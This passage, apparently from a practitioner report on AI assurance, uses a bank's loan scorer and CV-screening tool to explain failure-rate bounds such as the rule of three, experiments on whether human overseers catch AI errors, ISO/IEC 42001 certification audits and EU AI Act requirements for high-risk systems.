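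Logs let the bank reconstruct a decision later. A useful log records the inputs, the software version, the score, the threshold, the time, and anything a person did in response. If the bank discovers in June that a data feed has been faulty since March, it needs the logs to find out which applicants to contact.

The bank also has to test whether it can stop the system and reverse its decisions. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, separates three situations that call for different tests. In the first, nobody notices the error. For example, an agent from the app-building company Lovable wrote an access check that let in the people it should have blocked, and the fault went out in more than 170 apps. In the second, people see the failure but have no real opportunity to stop the action. In the third, they try to stop the system, override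 it or take over, but don't regain control.

A drill can test the last two. The bank might switch off the scorer during a busy hour and count the decisions that still go out. If the stop takes 40 minutes to work and the scorer handles 30 applications an hour, 20 more applicants will get a decision from a system the bank believes it has stopped. The bank can then reverse a batch of test refusals and check whether the correction reaches every system that received the original decision.

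### The rule of three

Some failures, such as paying out ten times the sum requested, are so serious that the bank hopes to see none in testing. Wrongful refusals are too common for the bank to expect none, but it can measure their rate and give a confidence interval. If a test finds none of the rare, serious failures, the bank must still judge how much that result proves.

Suppose the system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is then

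(1 − p)ⁿ

The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 2.996/n ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, n trials without a serious failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, the bank therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure (29,956 without the approximation). A pilot of 300 such decisions shows only that the rate is below about 1 in 100, so a bank making 200,000 decisions a year could still have nearly 2,000 serious failures. Driverless vehicles need so many test miles for the same reason.

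The 95% means that if the true failure rate were 1 in 10,000 or worse, the system would complete 30,000 trials without a failure at most about 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the system is safe. If one trial fails, the test is still useful, but the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n for n trials, so the bank would need about 47,000 trials to support the same claim.

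The bound is weaker when trials aren't independent. Testers might produce 30,000 applications by making ten versions of each of 3,000 real ones, with different wording or amounts. If the system always handles the ten versions the same way, the test contains only 3,000 independent trials and the bound is 1 in 1,000. Trials can also share a hidden cause. If an outside data feed stays up throughout a week-long test, the test can't reveal a failure that happens only when the feed goes down.

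The bound may not hold in use if the trials are unrepresentative. Suppose the test includes no self-employed people, who make up 5% of the bank's applicants, and the system fails for 1 in 100 of them. The system could pass every trial and still fail for at least 1 in 2,000 applicants, five times the limit. Including a few self-employed people would not be enough, because if they account for 300 of the 30,000 trials and the system passes them all, the bound on its failure rate for that group is only 1 in 100.

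The calculation also assumes that the testers recognise every failure. If they notice only half, they need about 60,000 trials with no observed failures to establish the same bound. The bank should also ask how many tests the provider ran. A system that fails once in 10,000 decisions on average has a 5% chance of passing a 30,000-trial test, so a provider who runs 20 such tests has a 64% chance of getting at least one pass to show customers.

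### The draft European standard on human oversight

Few organisations will run 30,000 independent trials, and many will rely on human oversight instead. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting a standard for such oversight, prEN 18229-3, to support Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires it for high-risk systems. They intend the standard mainly for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market or into service. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the edition of the draft from DIN, the German standards body, and its table of contents shows what the standard covers.

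The draft places oversight within risk management, starting with identifying risk scenarios and then considering the reaction timeframe. For the bank, this means comparing how long a person needs to notice a problem and respond with how long it takes for the harm to occur. The harm may take days after a loan refusal but less than a second after an instant transfer. A separate clause covers cases where it is technically infeasible for a person to intervene in real time, so the draft does not treat a stop button as a solution in every case. Other clauses cover overload and conflict, and the review of who has which oversight task.

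The draft then lists three categories of oversight measure. Retrospective review takes place after the output, so it suits decisions that the bank can still reverse. Alert-triggered intervention brings in a person when the system or a monitor raises a warning. This works only if mistakes trigger the alert, and a scorer that gives a wrong output with high confidence may never trigger one. Continuous monitoring has a person watching throughout, but that person's attention can lapse.

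The draft lists four functions for the person who intervenes: disregard, override, reverse and safe state transition. At the bank, an officer might disregard a recommendation by deciding without it, override a refusal by approving the loan, or reverse a refusal that has already gone out. A safe state might be one in which the scorer stops deciding and every application goes to staff.

The draft treats awareness of automation bias and testing for it as separate subjects. The difference matters because an organisation can easily document awareness. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) predicts that compliance tests will range from simple checklists to experiments on whether oversight works in a particular setting. A checklist might include whether the overseer knows that people tend to trust AI outputs too much, but an organisation could tick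 that box without learning whether its overseers catch errors.

Providers may leave some oversight measures to the deployer, and the draft covers the conditions for doing so and how much risk may remain. A bank should therefore check the instructions for use to see which measures it has to put in place itself. The draft has separate requirements for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. These include technical measures to prevent unreviewed identifications and ways to keep the manual reviewers independent.

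DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, so the wording may still change. A draft gives no presumption of conformity, the legal benefit that comes with a harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal. Part 1 of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1), on logging, went to enquiry on 28 May 2026. Part 1 was earlier planned to cover logging, transparency and human oversight together, and the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, still describes it that way. A provider that says it follows "prEN 18229-1" may therefore mean a version that covers human oversight or one that doesn't.

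The international counterpart is ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (DIS 42105, 2025). The draft entered its enquiry stage on 24 November 2025, and the German comment period ended on 16 February 2026. It extends TS 8200, an earlier specification on the controllability of AI systems, and applies to all types of organisation. As its title indicates, it offers guidance, so a provider's statement that it "follows ISO/IEC 42105" would give the bank little to verify.

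### Whether overseers catch bad outputs

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports one of the largest experiments on this question. In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) asked 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to each choose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed.

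The researchers assigned 460 professionals to decide alone, 474 to receive advice from a "fair" AI, and 477 to receive it from a "generic" one. The fair model did not use sex or nationality, while the generic model used both, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants this and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

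The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, which discriminated. Those who decided alone tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared but the nationality bias remained. With the generic AI, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians. Human oversight therefore did not prevent the discrimination, even after an explicit warning.

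Yet when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following its advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Participants' own preferences affected their choices about as much with either AI as without one. In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 volunteers tended to put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

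An American experiment on screening CVs found a larger shift. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) recruited 528 people online, who completed 1,526 usable scenarios. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for interview. Two candidates were white men, two were equally qualified Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. Choosing three usually meant favouring one group.

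For high-status jobs, participants had an estimated 49% chance of favouring the white candidates without advice. This rose to 75% when the simulated AI was moderately biased towards those candidates and to 90% when it recommended only them. When the bias was reversed, the figures fell to 25% and 9%. Wilson and colleagues took the moderate level of bias from tests of real language models. At that level, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the AI's recommendations. In some conditions, the advice influenced even people who considered it poor. Wilson notes in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that, in one survey, 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review.

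The two experiments' results may differ because the American participants were choosing between nearly equal options, so they lost nothing by following the advice and saved time. The European professionals had money at stake and saw applicants who differed in education, income and interview score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds that the size of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability. But biased advice changed the outcomes in both experiments, including the one where people often ignored it.

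People who oversee AI agents face a different task, because they have to check finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect that passed the automatic checks. The participants knew that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code, yet in the 71 cases with usable results, they fixed only 28 of the silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They readily noticed defects that made the checks fail.

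Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although those groups had only six and seven people, respectively. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect, compared with 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. This suggests that a bank can learn more from how long its reviewers take than from how sure they feel.

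A visible failure sharpened people's attention only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These are small numbers from a laboratory, but they give a reason to doubt that reviewers will stay alert while a good system produces hundreds of correct outputs in a row.

If reviewers at a bank caught the same 39% of serious failures, they would reduce a rate of 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,650. That would help, but it would fall far short of the 1 in 10,000 that the bank might need. Reviewers of loan decisions could catch a larger or smaller share, and the bank can only find out by measuring it.

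People may also notice a problem without acting on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct outputs. But they revised their own ratings in only 21% of instances with a planted error, compared with 17% where the AI was right. A better interface may not solve this. The three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) included a new interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

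A counter-example comes from the courts, where *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who check debt-collection filings against a list of legal requirements. The assistant raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time they spent on each requirement by more than a quarter. On the requirement about the debt's balance when the lender wrote it off, they made 62% fewer errors. The assistant gave citations, so reviewers could check its answers against the filing. A loan officer can check an applicant's stated income in the same way, but not a prediction of whether the applicant will repay, because no document shows that.

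### Green's objection to human oversight

Before most of these experiments, Ben Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws in them. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot perform the oversight described in the policies. Second, the policies therefore make it seem acceptable for governments to use faulty algorithms. Vendors and agencies can then avoid accountability, because there is always an official who could have intervened.

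Because of the second flaw, a bank that would never let a scorer with a known defect decide alone might accept the same scorer if an officer reviewed its decisions. If the officer catches few of the errors, applicants are worse off than if the bank had decided not to use the scorer.

Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide empirical evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval. A private bank has no equivalent of this public review, but its board or risk committee could demand the same evidence before approving the scorer.

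People do sometimes catch a system's errors. Green notes that in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screened reports of child abuse and neglect were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong. The court-filing study also suggests that people can catch errors. These results count against a general claim that oversight fails, but Green's demand for evidence still stands, because nobody could have known where oversight would work without testing it.

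Another reply is that human oversight has purposes besides catching errors. It gives an applicant someone to appeal to, and it lets an organisation respond to circumstances the system's designers did not foresee. These are fair reasons to keep people involved, but they don't show that human involvement makes the system accurate or unbiased.

The JRC's researchers largely share Green's preference for looking beyond the individual reviewer. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) calls for clear rules on when to override the AI, continuous monitoring of outcomes, and data that shows decision-makers their own performance and possible biases. These measures apply to the officer and the scorer as one system. The bank can test that system's final decisions for errors and bias, just as it tests the scorer's outputs.

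The bank could start by mixing 100 deliberately wrong drafts into its officers' normal work, with a safeguard to keep those drafts from reaching any applicant. If the officers corrected 80, the 95% interval for their catch rate would be about 71% to 87%. The bank should also count the correct drafts that the officers changed for the worse, because an officer who overrides the scorer at random will also catch some of its mistakes.

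## Does ISO/IEC 42001 certification test the AI system?

An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier checks how a company manages its AI systems, but doesn't have to run any of them. ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023 for organisations that develop, provide or use AI. It sets no limit on error rates or on differences between groups. If a bank asks the seller of its loan-scoring system for test results, the seller may send an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate instead. The certificate still has some value to the bank, because the certifier checks whether the seller tests its systems as it said it would.

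### What the standard requires

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces unchanged from the international edition. The organisation works out its role, such as provider or user, and decides which activities the management system covers (clause 4). Top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities (clause 5). The organisation plans how to deal with risks (clause 6), supplies competent staff and keeps documents (clause 7), and carries out its plans (clause 8). It monitors the results, audits itself and reports to top management (clause 9), and corrects what went wrong (clause 10).

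Clause 6 matters most for bias and autonomous decisions. The organisation first sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable. It then identifies risks, estimates their likelihood and their consequences for itself, individuals and society, and compares the results with its criteria. It must also carry out an AI system impact assessment of how the system's use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies, and consider the findings in its risk assessment. A lender that never considered the applicants rejected by its scoring system would therefore not meet the requirements, even though the clause doesn't mention fairness.

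The organisation then chooses controls, which are measures that change a risk or keep it in check. It compares these with the 38 controls in Annex A to make sure it has left out nothing necessary. Nine of the Annex A controls cover the system's life cycle, five cover data and five cover resources. The rest cover policies, internal organisation, impact assessment, information for users and others, responsible use, and relations with suppliers and customers.

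An organisation doesn't have to adopt all 38 controls, and it can add its own. It records its choices in a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion or exclusion. For example, a bank that only buys scoring systems might leave out the control on documenting a system's design. The responsible managers must approve the plan for treating risks and accept any remaining risk.

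### Where bias, human oversight and testing appear

The table shows where the standard mentions these subjects. No entry comes with an acceptance threshold.

| Subject | Clauses 4–10 (requirements) | Annex A (controls) | Annex B (guidance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | No mention | No mention | Records about data (B.4.3, B.7.3), effects on society (B.5.5), development objectives (B.6.1.2), data quality (B.7.4) |
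| Fairness | No mention | No mention | Effects on people (B.5.4), objectives (B.6.1.2, B.9.3), data quality (B.7.4), reports of unfairness (B.8.3) |
| Human oversight | No mention | No mention | Roles and staff (B.3.2, B.4.6), impact records (B.5.3), development (B.6.1.3), information for users (B.8.2), use (B.9.3, B.9.4) |
| Verification and validation of the system | No mention | Measures and criteria (A.6.2.4), staff for verification (A.4.6) | Objectives (B.6.1.2), testing (B.6.2.4), deployment (B.6.2.5), records (B.6.2.7, B.8.5) |

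Fairness also appears in the introduction and in Annex C, which is purely informative. Annex C warns that inappropriate use of AI for automated decisions can be unfair to some people. ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, cites that passage to support its statement that ISO 42001 "mandates" AI development "without bias", but the passage contains no such requirement.

The organisation must consider the guidance in Annex B when it implements its controls, but it doesn't have to follow the guidance, or explain in the statement of applicability why it chose not to. This is less obvious from the annex's heading, which describes it as normative, the usual term for binding text.

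The control closest to a test of the system is A.6.2.4. An organisation that adopts it must define and document verification and validation measures and specify criteria for using them. The control doesn't mention comparing groups. Its guidance is more specific and suggests test data that represents the intended use, criteria for release, and acceptable error rates. If the system can't meet the organisation's criteria, the organisation should "reconsider or manage the deficiencies", which could mean withdrawing the system or releasing it with a warning.

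The guidance on monitoring gives the example of an organisation that chooses its own minimum F1 score, a single number that combines the positive predictive value with the true positive rate. A credit-scoring system could reach a high F1 score overall while refusing creditworthy women far more often than creditworthy men. Under the guidance on bias, organisations should adjust the model and data until performance and fairness are "acceptable for the use case", which again leaves the limit to them.

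For autonomous decisions, the guidance suggests giving human reviewers the authority to override the system and considering whether automated decision-making is appropriate. It also recommends training the people who oversee the system. It doesn't suggest measuring how many of the system's errors they catch.

A company can still use these controls to structure serious testing. The AI Verify Foundation (2024), a Singaporean body with its own testing framework, has matched some of its checks on fairness and human oversight to the life-cycle controls. But the company decides whether to run those checks, and a certificate doesn't show whether it did.

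### How the audit works

NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board, lists the rules for certifiers. The company proposes the scope of certification, and the certifier must make sure the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. Before the audit, the certifier asks whether the company will withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. The audit goes ahead if the certifier decides it can do an adequate job without this material.

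Stage 1 is mainly a document review. The auditors study the policy, the risk assessment and the design of the management system to judge whether the company is ready for a full audit. The *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* from LRQA, a large British certifier, says the visit usually takes two days. The certifier reviews the auditors' written report before deciding whether to proceed.

In stage 2, part of the auditors' job is to confirm that the company "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures". They interview staff, watch them work and read records. For a loan scorer, they might ask for the test plan, read the bias report on version 4.2 and check who approved the release. They look only at a sample, so they might not open the bias reports on version 4.1 or the company's fraud detector. The audit report must include a disclaimer about sampling.

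The auditors record a nonconformity when they find that the company has not met a requirement. They must name the requirement and describe the evidence, so they can't record one just because a system makes them uneasy. The company has to analyse the cause and correct the problem. The certifier must verify that a major nonconformity has been corrected before it grants the certificate, but it can accept a plan for correcting a minor one. The people who carried out the audit must not make the certification decision.

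The certificate lasts three years. Auditors return for surveillance audits in the first and second years, and carry out a fuller recertification audit before the certificate expires. Surveillance audits cover complaints, earlier nonconformities, internal audits and progress towards the company's objectives, but need not cover the whole management system.

Between audits, the company must report changes that could affect the management system's ability to meet the standard. NABCB's examples include a new owner, new key staff and a different scope, but not a retrained model. A company that retrains its scorer every month could therefore release about 36 versions under one certificate, while auditors sample its records once a year.

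### Audit time and the auditors' expertise

Certifiers calculate the length of an audit mainly from the number of people who work on AI. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits* gives figures that it attributes to ISO/IEC 42006, the 2025 standard for certifiers of AI management systems:

| People working on AI | Days for an AI producer | Days for a developer, provider or user | Days for a company with several roles |
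|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 26–45 | 8.5 | 6 | 11.5 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 9 | 17.5 |

In this scheme, a producer is responsible for the whole process from design to deployment. Part-time work counts as a fraction, so a producer with 30 people working full-time on AI and 20 working half-time has a headcount of 40 and needs 8.5 auditor-days. NSAI, which is Ireland's national standards body and a certifier, then adjusts that figure by percentages for regulated sectors, complex systems, sensitive uses and reliance on third parties.

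Five auditor-days is about 40 hours, including time to write the report. If the auditors spread those hours evenly over the 38 controls, they would have about an hour for each and no time for clauses 4 to 10. In an hour, an auditor can read a bias report and ask good questions about it, but can't repeat the test on thousands of applicants.

ISO's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (ISO/IEC 42006, 2025) sets fairly demanding rules on auditors' expertise. Each auditor must have worked full-time in IT or data protection for at least four years and have at least a year of experience with AI. Auditors also need 24 hours of relevant training and recent experience of auditing management systems. A team leader normally needs experience of three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but information-security audits can count instead during a transition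 period of up to two years after 2025.

The audit team as a whole must know about impact assessment, data quality and bias, including the ISO/IEC report on bias, TR 24027. It must also be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed. A team with this knowledge should notice if a company has tested its scorer only on men. Certifiers may not advise clients on AI management, carry out clients' internal audits or outsource the certification audit. These rules reduce some conflicts of interest, but the client still pays the certifier.

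### An example: a large gap that the company accepts

Suppose the company that makes the loan scorer has a written procedure for testing bias. Before each release, the company compares the scorer's true positive rates for women and men and accepts a difference of up to 12 percentage points. In the latest test, the scorer approves 1,840 of 2,000 creditworthy men (92%) and 1,660 of 2,000 creditworthy women (83%). The gap is 9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 11. Creditworthy women are therefore more than twice as likely as creditworthy men to be refused. Because the gap is within the company's limit, the company files the result, a manager signs it, and the scorer goes on sale.

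The auditor can't record a nonconformity just because 9 points seems too large, since no requirement sets a smaller limit. The auditor could object to other things:

| What the auditor finds | Possible objection |
|---|---|
| The version on sale has no test report | The company didn't follow its own procedure |
| The company's stated objective is a gap below 5 points | The company hasn't achieved its objective, which the auditor must check |
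| The impact assessment states that women and men get equal results | The assessment contradicts the company's own evidence about the effects on a group |
| Nobody with authority accepted the remaining risk | Clause 6 requires the responsible managers to accept it |
| Nobody considered discrimination law | The company hasn't shown how it will meet the legal requirements that apply to it |

The auditor can object that the company didn't consider the law, but doesn't rule on whether the gap is unlawful. NABCB's checklist says that a certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit".

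A determined auditor might go further and question the 12-point limit itself. The company's criteria must help it distinguish acceptable from unacceptable risks, and its risk assessments must be able to produce valid results. If the company can't explain why it chose 12 points, the auditor can reasonably object. But if the company explains that a smaller gap would mean more defaults, and the responsible manager has approved that reasoning, the auditor has little basis for an objection. The auditor can still note an opportunity for improvement, but isn't allowed to recommend a specific solution, such as a 3-point limit.

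Suppose a second company sets a limit of 3 points, measures a gap of 3.5 points and releases its scorer without the approval its procedure requires. The auditor should record a nonconformity, even though this scorer treats women much more equally than the first one. Once the second company has corrected the lapse, both companies can hold the same kind of certificate. A buyer can't tell from the certificates which scorer has the larger gap.

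The result would be similar if the first company let its scorer reject applicants without human review. The auditor could check that the company had assessed the risk and followed its own rules for automated decisions, but no clause requires the company to show that the rate of serious failures is below a particular limit.

### The case for certifying the management system

Defenders of certification reasonably reply that a bias test covers one version of a system at one time. NSAI argues that certification ensures companies systematically identify and reduce risks, including risks to fairness, throughout a system's life. A company with a working management system should have someone responsible for the next test, money to pay for it, and a way for complaints to reach the people who can act on them.

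Suppose a test shows that a scorer has exceeded the company's limit because it penalises breaks in employment. A laboratory could stop after reporting the gap, but clause 10 requires the certified company to deal with the consequences, determine the cause, find out whether its other scorers have the same problem, and check that the correction worked. Internal audits and management reviews make it harder for staff to forget the problem, and an outside auditor will ask about it the following year.

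However, this process starts only when the company fails to meet a requirement, which can be one it set itself. In the earlier example, the 9-point gap was within the company's limit, so it wouldn't by itself trigger a correction. The defence therefore works best for companies that have already chosen sensible limits. It also rests largely on how management systems should work, and NSAI, which sells the certification, gives no figures comparing the systems of certified and uncertified companies.

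Buyers can use both a management audit and a test of the AI system. ISO expects some AI product certification schemes to include ISO/IEC 42001 certification. Such a scheme could use the audit to check that testing will continue, and a separate test to measure what the current version does.

### Take-up and accreditation

It is hard to say how many organisations hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), which summarises ISO's annual count, covers 16 standards but not this one. It lists 1,474,118 certificates for quality management and 96,709 for information security. European standards bodies began considering ISO/IEC 42001 for adoption in November 2025, but they are also writing a separate standard, EN 18286, for quality management under the EU AI Act.

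The number of accredited certifiers is growing. In 2025, the British accreditation body UKAS named seven certifiers close to completing its pilot programme and reported that 12 more were applying. UKAS later confirmed that BSI, the British standards body's certification business, was the first to gain accreditation, which BSI (2025) announced on 17 November. ISOQAR had followed by March 2026, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026), and LRQA has announced its accreditation. BSI (2026) now also holds accreditation from the American and Dutch bodies, ANAB and RvA.

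Some ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are older than the rules for the bodies that issue them. Tesseract Academy's *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026) points out that companies could buy certification for about 19 months before those rules, ISO/IEC 42006, came out in July 2025. ANAB accredited its first certifier, Schellman, in September 2024 under more general requirements. The early certificates still have some value, but the auditors who first granted them didn't have to meet the newer rules on AI expertise. A three-year certificate from January 2025 could remain valid until January 2028.

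### How a buyer can check a certificate

Public registers don't always show which certification bodies are accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. In August 2026, Tesseract Academy, a consultancy that sells checks of this kind, searched more than 9,000 records in UKAS's public register and found no mention of the standard. At that time, a buyer could confirm BSI's accreditation on UKAS's news page but not in its register. The consultancy couldn't read ANAB's directory with its software and didn't obtain RvA's, so its finding applies only to the United Kingdom.

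Tesseract Academy also reports that IAF CertSearch, the global database of accredited certificates, doesn't let users list all the certificates from one certifier. Tesseract Academy advises buyers to get the certificate number from the seller and to ask which body accredited the certifier for ISO/IEC 42001 specifically, and when.

The bank can then contact the certifier, which must normally confirm a certificate's status and scope on request. This is worth doing even if the certificate looks genuine, because the certifier can suspend it before its expiry date. Suspension makes the certification temporarily invalid, but the seller may still have the original PDF.

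The bank should also ask for the statement of applicability. The certificate must identify the version the auditors used, so the bank can check that it has the right one. If the seller excluded control A.6.2.4, the bank should ask why a company that sells a loan scorer considered verification and validation unnecessary. If the seller included it, the bank can ask for the test criteria and the latest results. The seller might refuse, because the standard requires it to make its controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate". If it does, the bank will know that the seller has a certified management system, but not whether that system includes a bias test or what limit the seller uses.

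## What must be checked under the EU AI Act before a high-risk system is sold or used?

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates AI systems much as older EU laws regulate lifts and medical devices. Before a provider sells a high-risk system, or starts using one it built for itself, it must assess the system against a list of legal requirements, sign a declaration that the system meets them and attach the CE marking. The assessment covers the system as well as the provider's procedures, so it goes further than ISO/IEC 42001 certification. But for most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including hiring and credit, the provider carries out the assessment itself. The Act also sets no numerical limit on errors or on differences between groups.

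Suppose the bank wants to buy a tool that reads CVs and ranks the applicants for each job. The Act's requirements for such a tool do not apply until 2 December 2027, because the EU amended the Act in July 2026. The amending law is *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows how the Act's articles now read.

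### Whether the CV tool is high-risk

Under Article 6, an AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. The product rule applies when a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift, needs a third-party assessment and the AI is either a safety component of that product or the product itself. Annex III lists the uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The employment entry includes systems for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, so it covers the CV tool. The list also includes scoring people's creditworthiness, but not detecting financial fraud.

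A system with a listed use can still be exempt from the rules for high-risk systems if it poses no significant risk of harm and fits one of four descriptions. It can perform a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs into a single format. It can improve work that a person has already completed, for example by tidying the wording of a recruiter's assessment. It can flag that a recruiter's past grades depart from their usual pattern, as long as it doesn't replace or influence the assessment without proper human review. Or it can do preparatory work, such as indexing CVs so that recruiters can search them.

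These exemptions don't apply to a system that profiles people, which means automatically evaluating something about them from personal data, such as their likely performance at work. A tool that ranks applicants by how well they would do the job is profiling them, so it is high-risk even if a recruiter makes every final decision and the seller calls it "decision support".

Providers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies. They must document their reasoning before the sale and register the system in an EU database. The Digital Omnibus kept both duties but shortened the database entry, which no longer has to include a summary of the provider's grounds. The public can see which exemption the provider relied on, but not why. National authorities can ask for the full assessment, and the bank can require it as a condition of buying. If an authority finds that a provider misclassified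 a system to avoid the requirements, the provider faces a fine.

### What the provider must check

Article 9 requires a risk management process that continues throughout the tool's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for both the intended use and foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. It must also revise the analysis in light of experience after the sale. For example, the CV tool might mark down older applicants because of the dates on their degrees. A foreseeable misuse might be a busy manager rejecting everyone outside the top 20, although the instructions require recruiters to read every application.

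The provider must be able to judge the risk that remains after these measures acceptable, but Article 9 doesn't say how much risk is acceptable. The provider must also test the tool before selling it, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that are appropriate to its purpose. One provider could set a minimum impact ratio of 0.9 and another 0.7, and both would have defined a threshold in advance. An authority could argue that 0.7 is not appropriate for hiring, but the Act gives no figure to support that argument.

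Article 10 requires the data for training, validating and testing the model to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the place and setting where people will use the system. A provider that trained the CV tool on applications to American technology firms would need to show that the data also suits a bank in Portugal. The provider must examine the data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them.

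Article 10 contains little about bias in a system's outputs, but the Act's documentation rules partly address it. The technical documentation must describe the metrics the provider used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts, and include signed and dated test reports. The instructions for use must, where appropriate, give the system's performance for specific groups. A provider that never compared results for women and men would struggle to write this documentation honestly.

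Article 14 requires the provider to design the tool so that the people overseeing it can interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. The article does not require a person to approve each rejection, though it does, with some exceptions, require two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it.

The AI Act allows a CV-screening tool to reject applicants on its own, but EU data-protection law restricts decisions that significantly affect people and are based solely on automated processing. Article 14 of the AI Act does not set a minimum share of errors that human overseers must catch, and the standard meant to support it, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft.

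Article 15 requires the system to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the instructions must state the accuracy level and how the provider measured it. The bank can write that figure into the contract. For a CV tool, however, accuracy depends on what counts as the right answer. If the provider compares the tool's rankings with recruiters' past choices, a tool that copies those recruiters' prejudices will look very accurate.

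Article 15 also covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become inputs for its later operation. Suppose recruiters interview only the applicants the tool ranks highest, and the provider retrains the tool on the people the bank hired. Good applicants whom the tool ranked low will never appear in the new data as successes. If each retraining cuts the impact ratio (women's selection rate divided by men's) by a tenth, the ratio falls from 1 to 0.90, then to 0.81 and then to 0.73. A provider who requires a ratio of at least 0.8 for every version would stop the third retrained version, but one who compares each version only with the previous one would see a modest change each time.

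Article 15's specific rule applies to systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. Article 10 more broadly requires providers to look for bias, especially where outputs influence later inputs. The provider of the CV tool would therefore have to consider the feedback loop even if it retrained the tool in its own offices and sent the bank a new version each quarter.

Finally, Article 17 requires a written quality management system. It must include a strategy for complying with the Act, procedures for testing before, during and after development, and arrangements for managing data, monitoring the AI system after sale and reporting serious incidents. Small providers can scale the quality management system to their size, and the Digital Omnibus extends this allowance to somewhat larger companies. But they must still be rigorous enough to make their high-risk AI systems comply.

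### Using sensitive data to look for bias

To test for ethnic bias, a provider needs to know or estimate applicants' ethnic origin. EU data-protection law treats ethnic origin as a special category of personal data, along with religion, health, sexual orientation and a few others, and generally forbids organisations to process such data without a specific legal ground. Sex and age are not special categories, so the provider can compare results for women and men under the ordinary data-protection rules. It needs an additional legal ground to compare ethnic groups or people with and without a health condition.

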